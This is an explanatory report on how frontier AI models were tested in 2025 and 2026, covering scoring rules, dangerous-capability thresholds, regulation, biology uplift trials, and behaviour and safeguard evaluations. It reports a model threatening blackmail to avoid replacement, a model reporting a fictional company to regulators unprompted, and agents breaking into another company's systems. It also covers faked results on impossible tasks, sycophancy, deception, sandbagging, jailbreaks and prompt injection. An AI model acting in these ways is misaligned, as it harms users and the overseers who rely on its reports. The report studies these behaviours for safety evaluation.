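# How Frontier AI Models Were Evaluated in 2025, and Why Results from Different Developers Are Hard to Compare

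## What a frontier AI evaluation is and who ran them in 2025

A frontier AI evaluation is a structured test of one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It examines what the model can do, how it tends to act, or whether its protections against misuse work. The leading companies that train these models, known as developers, ran such tests before their major releases in 2025 and published some of the results. The tests covered subjects ranging from biological weapons and hacking to flattery, invented facts and false claims of having finished a task. Specialist groups and government institutes also ran tests.

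Developers use evaluation results to decide whether to release a model and what protections to attach to it. Customers, journalists and regulators also compare results from different companies. This is harder than it looks because a score depends on much besides the model.

### The parts of an evaluation

Every evaluation has a model, a set of tasks, a harness, a scoring rule and a claim based on the score. For example, OpenAI tested the hacking skill of GPT-5, which it released on 7 August 2025, and its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the set-up in some detail.

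The model was gpt-5-thinking, the GPT-5 model that reasons at length before answering. The tasks were more than 100 public "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver must break into a program or machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. The harness is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory and runs the loop that lets it act. Here it gave the model a Linux computer stocked with hacking tools and a way to run commands on it. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported the score as pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. The claim was that the GPT-5 models fall short of "High" cyber capability, a level at which OpenAI's policy requires stronger protections.

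A different scoring rule would have produced a different number from the same runs. If a model solves a challenge on a fraction p of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability that it solves the challenge at least once in twelve attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^12. For p = 10%, that is about 72%, so a score of 10% in one report and 72% in another may reflect the same ability.

The number of attempts is part of the budget, which also includes the tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), time and money that testers allow for a task. In a second hacking test, set in simulated computer networks, OpenAI had earlier given its ChatGPT agent 16 attempts at one of the easier scenarios, and all of them failed. With 30 attempts, the agent solved it once. An agent with a true success rate of one in 30 would fail all 16 attempts about 58% of the time, so the earlier result was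 weak evidence that the agent couldn't solve the scenario.

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. They can write better prompts, supply tools, allow more computing time for each answer, let the model try repeatedly, or train it further. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of part of a European code of practice from July 2025, lists most of these methods. Developers who sign the code promise to match the elicitation that a realistic misuser could manage. A low score caused by weak elicitation looks the same as one caused by a lack of ability. OpenAI presents its results for GPT-5's dangerous capabilities as a lower bound because further prompting, longer runs or a different harness might have revealed more ability.

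The claim is usually the weakest part of an evaluation because it rests on indirect measurements. To judge whether a model can help with a biological attack, testers measure something related, such as knowledge of virology or the time it takes to draft a plan. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs ("is the model capable?") from tests of what people achieve with it ("is the model useful?"). Tests of usefulness include uplift studies, in which some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it. These studies measure the risk more directly, but differences between participants also affect the results. In a 2024 RAND study of biological attack planning that CSET summarises, differences in participants' expertise were more likely to affect their success than access to a language model was.

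### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to get its best performance. For example, testers might give it a laboratory procedure that contains a mistake and check whether it finds the mistake.

A behaviour evaluation, which researchers often call a propensity evaluation, measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. For example, a user might ask about a chart but forget to attach it. The model can point out that the chart is missing or make up an answer. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of chart questions, it classed 87% of the answers from its earlier model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking.

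A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and monitoring stop misuse. It can include jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to trick a model into giving help it would otherwise refuse, such as help with a crime. OpenAI ran known jailbreaks against gpt-5-thinking and reported that 99.5% of the model's answers to prompts about non-violent crime stayed within policy, up from 98.5% for o3.

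A high score on that last test is good news, but a high score on a test of hacking or weapons knowledge is bad news for safety, or at least a reason to add protections, even though customers may be paying for the same skill. OpenAI's safety assessment of GPT-5 includes SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, as a sign of whether a model could speed up AI research, and companies also advertise their scores on it. On tests of behaviour, whether a higher score is better depends on what the testers count. OpenAI reports four deception tests together, and on three of them a lower number is better. On the fourth, AbstentionBench, a model scores higher by declining questions that have no answer, so gpt-5-thinking's 0.53 is an improvement on o3's 0.44.

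Refusals also complicate evaluation, because a refusal counts as a success in a safeguard evaluation but a failure in a capability evaluation. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, gave gpt-5-thinking a series of long biology tasks, some of which required it to act as an agent, carrying out steps with tools. With its safety training in place, the model refused every prompt, which was reassuring about its safeguards but left its biology skills unmeasured. Developers therefore also prepare a helpful-only model, a version they train to follow instructions without refusing. The helpful-only version scored 0.975 out of 1 on Fragment Design, one of the agent tasks.

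The helpful-only version of a model does not always score higher than the ordinary version. On SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions that models rarely refused, the ordinary version averaged 53.7% and the helpful-only version 42.9%. The two versions were labelled with different dates, 13 and 26 July, so they may have differed in more than their willingness to answer. Testers who want the best estimate of ability have reason to run both.

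### One model from training to release

Testing starts before a model is finished. Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, which testers can examine while there is still time to make changes. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks red-teaming checkpoints of gpt-5-thinking, which means attacking them on purpose to find where they fail. More than 70 Microsoft specialists did this by hand, and an automated tool added almost a million hostile conversations across 18 kinds of harm.

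Testing intensified as the launch approached. OpenAI ran its own evaluations in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and it reports more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 outside testers and experts. In one exercise, 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and policing tried to plan violent attacks with the help of two models whose names they could not see. They judged gpt-5-thinking safer than o3 in 65% of comparisons. In another, two outside groups spent two weeks testing for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the model will read. OpenAI considered ten of their 47 findings notable and changed its defences before release.

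The tested product and the released product therefore differ a little, sometimes by design. OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests at a higher verbosity (a setting that governs how much the model writes) than customers could select. It ran its biology tests on gpt-5-thinking-pro, a setting that uses more computing power on each answer, but did not repeat its general safety tests there because it considered the results for gpt-5-thinking a good guide. These choices are defensible, but every score for "GPT-5" comes from a particular version in a particular configuration.

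On launch day, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5. A system card is the report that a developer issues with a model, and it includes the model's safety tests. Some companies call theirs a model card. *Blueprints of Trust*, a 2025 paper on such documents, treats the model card as one component of a system card, which also covers the product around the model, but companies use the names loosely. Developers also use system cards to announce decisions. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but that it would apply the stronger protections as a precaution.

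Some problems appear only after the public starts using a model. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew a newly deployed version of GPT-4o, an earlier model, because it was sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree with its users. For GPT-5, OpenAI built a sycophancy test from conversations that resemble real use, and also measured sycophancy in early trials on live traffic. System cards can also change after launch. On 24 April 2026, more than eight months after GPT-5's release, OpenAI added a section to its card on whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. The card's comparison scores for older models that are live products come from their latest versions, so they may not match the figures OpenAI gave when those models launched.

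### Who did the testing

Developers' own teams ran most of the evaluations. They have the unreleased model, the helpful-only version and the computing power, but they also have an interest in the outcome. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025) compares eight developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

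A handful of outside groups recur in the developers' reports, each with its own speciality:

- METR, a non-profit, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own.
- Apollo Research looks for deception, including sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test.
- SecureBio covers biology. Its results in the GPT-5 card include scores for xAI's Grok 4, a rare case of a competitor's model in a developer's own safety report.
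- Irregular, a security company that still went by the name Pattern Labs when it tested GPT-5, covers hacking. It allowed the model 50 turns per challenge. GPT-5 solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones.

The UK and US governments each had a testing body, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a 2024 post on its methods, UK AISI said that it focuses on models likely to match or exceed the best then available, and that government evaluators can draw on national-security expertise. Testing by these and other outside groups had become routine for OpenAI by April 2026, when its *GPT-5.5* system card listed cyber evaluations by Irregular, CAISI and UK AISI, and a sandbagging evaluation by Apollo Research.

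Outside evaluators are not always independent. Microsoft, for example, is a major investor in OpenAI and sells its models. In the European code, the term "independent external" applies only to evaluators with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. That would seem to exclude Microsoft as an evaluator of OpenAI's models, and it is debatable whether it also excludes a small firm that depends on developers' fees. Outside evaluators' terms of access to models also vary.

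### What made testing close to obligatory

Until August 2025, the main rules on testing were ones developers wrote for themselves. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published policies by December 2025. Most set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company promises stronger protections. These thresholds are of little use unless somebody tests whether models have reached them. Nine of the twelve policies address when or how often to test, and seven address eliciting a model's full capabilities during tests. xAI's policy sets thresholds but addresses neither.

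The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to "perform model evaluation", including adversarial testing, according to the text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. This duty took effect on 2 August 2025, five days before GPT-5 came out. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce it for new models a year later and will gain it for existing models in August 2027, according to IDPC's *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection regulator.

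The code of practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Those who sign its safety chapter promise state-of-the-art evaluations before launch, lighter tests at set points during a model's life, and monitoring after release. They must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to or safer than one already judged safe, or they search early and find nobody qualified. The drafters suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. SecureBio had its helpful-only version of GPT-5 for at most twelve calendar days before launch, if the version's label gives its date.

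Signatories to the EU's code of practice must give the AI Office a full account of their tests, including the scoring and elicitation methods and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. They have to publish only a summary, and only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the three Chinese developers are not listed, but companies that don't sign must still comply with the law by other means.

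The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved on 29 September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card. *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts this public reporting with the EU's reports to regulators. The statute does not prescribe a test, harness or scoring rule, and a developer that used no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

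## Testing for dangerous capabilities against a threshold

Developers follow roughly the same sequence of steps to test for dangerous capabilities. They describe a harm, set a threshold of ability at which a model would make that harm more likely, and choose tasks that approximate the harmful activity. They measure how well people or weaker models do on those tasks, then try to get the best performance they can from the new model. Finally, someone decides whether the model has reached the threshold, falls short of it, or is too close to call. Two prominent cases in 2025, Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent, were too close to call.

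### From a harm to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) sets thresholds only for harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can measure it and can describe a plausible path from it to such a harm. The harm must also be impossible to cause with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met these conditions in 2025, but persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked before, did not.

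Developers' choice of harms also determines what they leave untested. Companies usually refer to CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), but their own tests concentrate on biology. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 says that the company runs no chemical tests of its own. Anthropic leaves nuclear and radiological testing to a US government agency, which shares only high-level results with the company.

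The stand-in tasks are usually easier than the real tasks they represent. A model that fails an easy stand-in will probably fail the real task too, so a low score can help rule out that the model has reached the threshold. A high score is much weaker evidence that it has, because a person following the model's advice could still fail at a step the test skipped.

Ruling out that a model has reached a threshold also depends on elicitation, or how well testers draw out its capabilities. Under OpenAI's policy, testers should approximate what the imagined attacker could get from the model by using its most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses and the best harness available. If the company plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), testers should also consider training it further, since an attacker could do the same.

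OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance. The results go to its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for deeper study, such as a laboratory trial. It weighs all the evidence, so one score above an indicative threshold doesn't determine its conclusion. OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendation.

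Anthropic gave some of its tests two cut-offs. On a set of long virology tasks, a score below 50% counted towards ruling out the need for stronger protections, and a score above 80% counted towards requiring them. A score in between meant more evaluation was needed.

### What the three companies promised

The table shows the thresholds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind used in 2025. It draws on OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's system card, METR's December 2025 comparison of company policies, and the Future of Life Institute's mid-2025 comparison of developers' tests.

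| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the label names | "High" and "Critical" are levels of model ability | "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) is a standard of protection, which thresholds such as CBRN-3 trigger | A "Critical Capability Level" is a level of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds protections |
| Biology and chemistry | **High:** meaningful help for novices in creating known threats. **Critical:** enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | **CBRN-3:** significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds. **CBRN-4:** substantial help for moderately resourced state programmes | **CBRN uplift level 1:** help for low- to medium-resourced actors that adds expected harm at severe scale |
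| Cyber | **High:** removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets. **Critical:** finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without people, or plans and runs new kinds of attack on hardened targets | No formal threshold | Separate levels for cyber uplift and cyber autonomy, as applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| AI research | **High:** equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. **Critical:** fully automated AI research | **ASL-4 autonomy:** fully automates the work of an entry-level, remote-only Anthropic researcher. **ASL-5 autonomy:** dramatically accelerates AI progress | A level for machine-learning research uplift, as applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro |
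| Point of comparison | Tools of 2021 for biology; researchers' 2024 baseline for AI research | Tools of 2023 for CBRN | A world without generative AI for CBRN |
| What follows | **High:** security controls and, for biology and cyber, safeguards before release. **Critical:** safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | **CBRN-3:** ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft | Protective measures, with conditions for halting release or development |

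OpenAI's "High" describes a model's ability, while Anthropic's "ASL-3" describes a set of protections, so the two labels aren't directly comparable. The companies also place the burden of proof differently. Anthropic's policy requires the higher standard if a model reaches a threshold or if the company hasn't yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. A model can therefore have ASL-3 protections without a finding that it needs them. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for models that reach High or Critical, though the company can apply them earlier and says it will start work on them when a model seems likely to reach one of those levels.

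OpenAI also allows itself to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must announce the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the other developer.

The definitions leave a lot of room for judgement. A commentary on LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that the High threshold in biology doesn't say whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. I think whether a model meets the threshold depends mostly on how one interprets the word "meaningful" in it, which testing can't settle.

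### Biology and chemistry

The cheapest biology tests are sets of questions. Google ran one of these, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), on Gemini 2.5 Pro. WMDP is a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to such weapons. It doesn't show whether a novice would know what to ask a model or could act on its answer.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) comes closer to laboratory practice. Its questions combine text with images and cover problems that virologists have to troubleshoot. In the hardest version, a model earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Human experts averaged 22.1%. In BioLP-Bench, another test of practical knowledge, a model has to find a mistake in a written laboratory procedure. Neither test measures the manual skill needed to carry out a procedure.

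Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that most public multiple-choice tests of this kind are saturated, meaning that models get close to a perfect score, but treats VCT as an exception. Anthropic used the word differently when it called VCT saturated in May 2025. Its pass mark was the experts' average score, which even the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten, so the company no longer learned anything new when a model passed.

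The results for Claude Opus 4 were mixed. On LAB-Bench, a public test of biology research skills, the model matched or beat people on three of the four parts that Anthropic chose, but fell well short on reading figures. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far below Anthropic's threshold of 27, although the company considered the human grading unreliable. On the two long virology tasks, which required working through a process with tools, it scored 0.83, above the cut-off of 0.80, and 0.72, in the undecided zone.

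Developers seldom reported uplift trials, which test the threat more directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July and found that only Anthropic had reported one. Anthropic's trial gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

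The control group averaged 25%, the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Claude Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reported the uplift as 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. It considered an uplift of up to 2.8× an acceptable risk and one of 5× or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8×, but Anthropic judged the result too close to that limit to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

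Anthropic gives a range of 13 percentage points either side of both the control and the Opus 4 averages, so the ratio could be as low as 1.3× or as high as 6.3×, although both extremes are unlikely. The trial could help to rule the threshold out or leave it undecided, but it could hardly have shown that a model had reached the upper line of 5×. With a control average of 25%, even a perfect score for every Claude user would have produced an uplift of only 4×.

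Anthropic also tested for the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns help for state programmes. It asked an expert to probe the model and ran six computational biology tasks. All the models scored clearly below the lower cut-off on four of them. On some tasks, models could score well by finding published answers, so a high score is weak evidence that they could analyse a new pathogen. A separate set of "creative biology" questions had no pass mark because nobody knew what score would be worrying. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was far from CBRN-4.

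### Two precautionary decisions

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025, its first release at that level. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had not determined whether the model needed those protections. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, "we at least feel it's close enough that we can't rule it out."

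Anthropic designed the protections only for CBRN misuse. Separate programs called classifiers scan prompts and answers as they pass and block certain CBRN material. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, a method that repeatedly gets past the safeguards and yields long chains of useful instructions. The measures aren't designed to stop a user from getting a single commonly available fact. More than 100 security controls protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

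I think the decision was reasonable on the evidence, though no single result required it. The uplift ratio was below Anthropic's lower threshold, one virology score was above the upper threshold, and outside experts saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process. Anthropic also had a practical motive to start early, because it could refine the protections before a model clearly needed them.

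Critics also complained that Anthropic had broken a promise to define the safety level above ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* recounts that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, but its policy of 14 May 2025 didn't publicly define it. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. The May policy did define CBRN-4 as a capability, so Anthropic still had something to test against.

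In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for users, as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's system card, *ChatGPT agent*, states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The classification was a precaution, but Fortune (2025) reported it as meaning that the model could provide such help.

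AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* observes that the product performed much like earlier models, including o3, on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, so a jump in scores doesn't explain the decision. It also notes that OpenAI had previously argued that its models were safe because they weren't capable enough to cause severe harm, but now relied on safeguards as well. Once a company relies on safeguards, the quality of its safeguard tests matters as much as the capability score. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way three weeks later.

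### Do the scores predict what people can do in a laboratory?

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this question in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous answers. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. The researchers who judged the results didn't know who belonged to which group.

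The five tasks together modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. One reason for choosing the models was their high scores on benchmarks, including VCT, but the models produced no visible gain on this measure.

Nine successes in total are too few to support a strong conclusion in either direction. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have been a serious hindrance or a considerable help. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but the internet group's rate was much lower than expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

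Results on other measures were more favorable to the model group. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The share of participants who reached a given step was higher in the model group for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored. Hong and colleagues also used a statistical model to pool data from all five tasks. They estimated that access to the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, so the models may have provided no benefit. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, it deserves less weight than the main result.

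Results on computer-based tasks were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biology problems, including VCT. Those with access were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets with an expert baseline. The models, which included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were from much the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. The two studies' ratios measure different things, and only ten people did most of the written questions, so comparing 4.16 with the laboratory trial's 1.4 doesn't show how much of a gain on written tests carries over to laboratory work. But the gap is a good reason to doubt that all of it does.

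The transcripts suggest some reasons. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often gave incorrect sequences and reagents for molecular cloning, and a novice may not recognise such errors. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows technique better than text does. Users may also not have made full use of the models. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image, and in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models alone often outperformed the novices using them.

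The trial's results therefore apply to novices using mid-2025 models after four hours of training in how to use them. Participants had GPT-5 for only about the last fortnight, and Claude Opus 4.1 for only the last few days. The upper limit of 2.62 doesn't apply to later models, more skilled users, or software that guides a person through the work, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as a worst-case estimate. By August 2026 OpenAI was treating new models as High in both biology and cyber, according to its *GPT-5.6 August update*. The trial can't confirm or refute that judgement, and it doesn't address CBRN-4, which concerns help for state programmes with expert teams.

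### Cyber

Cyber tests have an advantage over biology tests because a model can carry out the whole task on a computer and a program can check whether it succeeded. Cybench, for example, is a public collection of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions. OpenAI gave GPT-5 similar challenges.

Anthropic ran 39 of the Cybench challenges, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each solved 22. Anthropic also ran a wider set of challenges that overlaps with Cybench. Across the five categories with published results, Opus 4 solved 31 of 58 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 25. Difficulty affected the results more than the choice of model did. Opus 4 solved 23 of 29 easy challenges, 5 of 15 medium ones and 3 of 14 hard ones, with 30 attempts allowed at each.

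In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model is told that there is something to find and has only a small space to search. Anthropic notes that real systems usually run more complex software, receive frequent updates and resist repeated attempts to break in. Simulated networks, often called cyber ranges, recreate some of that difficulty by requiring the model to move through many machines. Anthropic used three, each with 25 to 50 machines, and Opus 4 did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on all of them. The model had a specialised harness with expert knowledge built in, so the results measure the model and harness together.

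Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold, so none of this could place Opus 4 above or below one. The company judged that its models didn't have "catastrophically risky capabilities" in cyber. OpenAI had two cyber thresholds, and in 2026 one of its models reached the higher one.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached its Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. On 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model, later released as GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the Critical threshold.

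The policy wasn't ready for this. In April 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the document two weeks before the Astra decision, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported. (The breach was an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.)

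A model that meets the Critical threshold can still be released to the public. In October, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra to paying ChatGPT users and outside software developers at half the price of its predecessor, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that it too meets the threshold. Terra keeps the protections that OpenAI built for Astra. The following month, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage, from research to use inside the company to public release. Reviewers judge whether the protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and the access it has. They use the capability threshold to determine how strong the protections need to be, but the threshold is no longer enough by itself to settle whether the model is released to the public.

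### Automated AI research

A model that can do AI research poses a less direct danger: it might speed up progress until companies can no longer test new models and protect against them in time. The tests cover parts of a researcher's job. OpenAI tested o3 on interview questions for research engineers, changes to OpenAI's own code, and PaperBench, in which a model tries to reproduce published research. Google used RE-Bench, a public set of research engineering problems.

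Anthropic first tested whether Claude Opus 4 had reached an early checkpoint, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The model solved an average of 16.6 of 42 harder problems from SWE-bench Verified (40%), below the 50% threshold. On a METR task that involves removing near-duplicate lines from a file, it succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts (33%), above the 20% cut-off. Anthropic declared the METR test saturated and stopped using it to rule out the checkpoint.

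Harder tests addressed the ASL-4 threshold. In one, Opus 4 had to speed up a small program that trains a language model. It made the program about three times as fast on average, while an expert had made it four times as fast. In another, Opus 4 had to optimise low-level code. Its best attempt ran almost 73 times as fast, a record for the test, but it was still below the threshold on the hardest version.

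A second suite, which Anthropic based on its own researchers' work, had a rule-out threshold of 0.6. Opus 4 scored 0.355, lower than the older Sonnet 3.7's 0.440. Anthropic was still looking for the cause but suspected its prompts suited the older model better. If so, some of the gap between Opus 4's score and the threshold came from weak elicitation.

These tasks come with a defined problem and usually a way to score the answer, so they leave out much of what a researcher does, such as choosing the problem and noticing when a result is wrong. METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can handle cover more of this work, but they don't show how much faster a whole company works with a model. OpenAI's High threshold depends on that speedup because it concerns a model's effect on every researcher at the company.

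Anthropic therefore also asked its own staff. Four researchers each spent more than two hours trying Opus 4 on their work, and none thought it could replace a junior researcher. The sample was small and the researchers had a stake in the result, but Anthropic suspected that measuring such effects inside the company might work better, and cost less, than building a representative set of tasks.

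## Testing how a model behaves and whether its safeguards hold

In most behaviour and safeguard evaluations, testers put the model in an invented situation, usually many times, and count how often something goes wrong. The count depends heavily on the situation they invent.

### How testers build a behaviour test

Testers first choose a behaviour and define it tightly enough that two people reading the same transcript would agree on whether it occurred. Anthropic, which ran simulated scenarios on models from six developers in 2026, divides failures into two broad kinds: harmful compliance, where the model carries out a harmful request, and agentic misalignment, where it acts against the user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. Testers also need to define milder faults, for example by deciding whether agreeing with a user's taste in music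 counts as flattery.

Testers next design a scenario that gives the model an opportunity for the behaviour and a reasonable way to avoid it. To test for flattery, a user might proudly present a weak business plan and ask for an opinion. To test for cheating, testers can set a coding task that has no honest solution, so the model must either admit this or fake a result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 includes a test called Claude Code Impossible Tasks. Anthropic corrected the card's figures for this test in September, more than three months after release, so figures copied before then may be wrong.

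In the best-known scenario of 2025, Claude Opus 4 read emails suggesting that a newer model would soon replace it, and had access to private information about the engineer responsible. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, the model threatened to leak that information in 84% of runs, even when told that its replacement would have similar values. Anthropic had deliberately limited the model's options to blackmail or accepting replacement. The 84% figure therefore shows that the model would blackmail someone under strong pressure, but it isn't an estimate of how often Opus 4 threatens people in ordinary use.

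In another scenario from the same round, set in a fictional drug company, Opus 4 found evidence of manipulated clinical trial data and, with only vague instructions, reported it to two US regulators and a newsroom. Some readers would call that misconduct by a software tool and others the right thing to do, so testers need a rule for classifying such cases before they see the transcripts.

Because a model's answers vary from run to run, testers repeat each scenario and vary its details. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, guidance for researchers applying to a $5 million grant programme, suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn ones. If a behaviour never appears in n independent samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 samples and 0.3% for 1,000.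 A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would probably not appear in either test, but a product that handles a million conversations a day would produce it about 100 times a day.

Finally, another language model usually grades the transcripts, and its reliability also needs checking. Anthropic recommends breaking a broad judgement into separate pass-or-fail questions. "Did the model state something it knew to be false?" and "Did it hide a failed step?" are easier to grade consistently than "How deceptive was it?" on a scale of ten.

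### Automated auditing

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, and people tend to write the ones they have already thought of. In automated auditing, other models do much of the work. A person writes a short instruction, such as "see whether the target will hide its own mistakes from a manager", where the target is the model being tested. A model called the auditor then invents the company, plays the user, and makes up the contents of files and the results of any tools the target tries to use, adapting to what the target does. Afterward, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it.

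Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic, also lets the auditor return to an earlier point in a conversation and try a different approach. The auditor often does this when the target refuses or writes that it seems to be in a test. One audit can therefore have several branches, and testers must decide how to combine them. If a target refuses in three branches of a single audit and complies in the fourth, a developer that counts branches will report a 25% failure rate, while one that counts audits will report 100%. Both rates fairly describe the same behavior.

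The scenario the auditor improvises also has to be believable. Testers have used Petri to imitate Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, working as a research assistant inside the company. They reproduced the real product's tools and pattern of requests so that the target model would see roughly what it sees in an ordinary job.

Automated audits cover far more than hand-written tests, but their results are harder to compare. The auditor responds differently to each model, so two models starting from the same instruction may end up in quite different conversations. A more skilful auditor also finds more faults, so a developer that upgrades its auditor between releases may make its new model look worse than the old one. OpenAI and Anthropic had a related problem in the summer of 2025 when, according to OpenAI, each ran its own tests on the other's public models.

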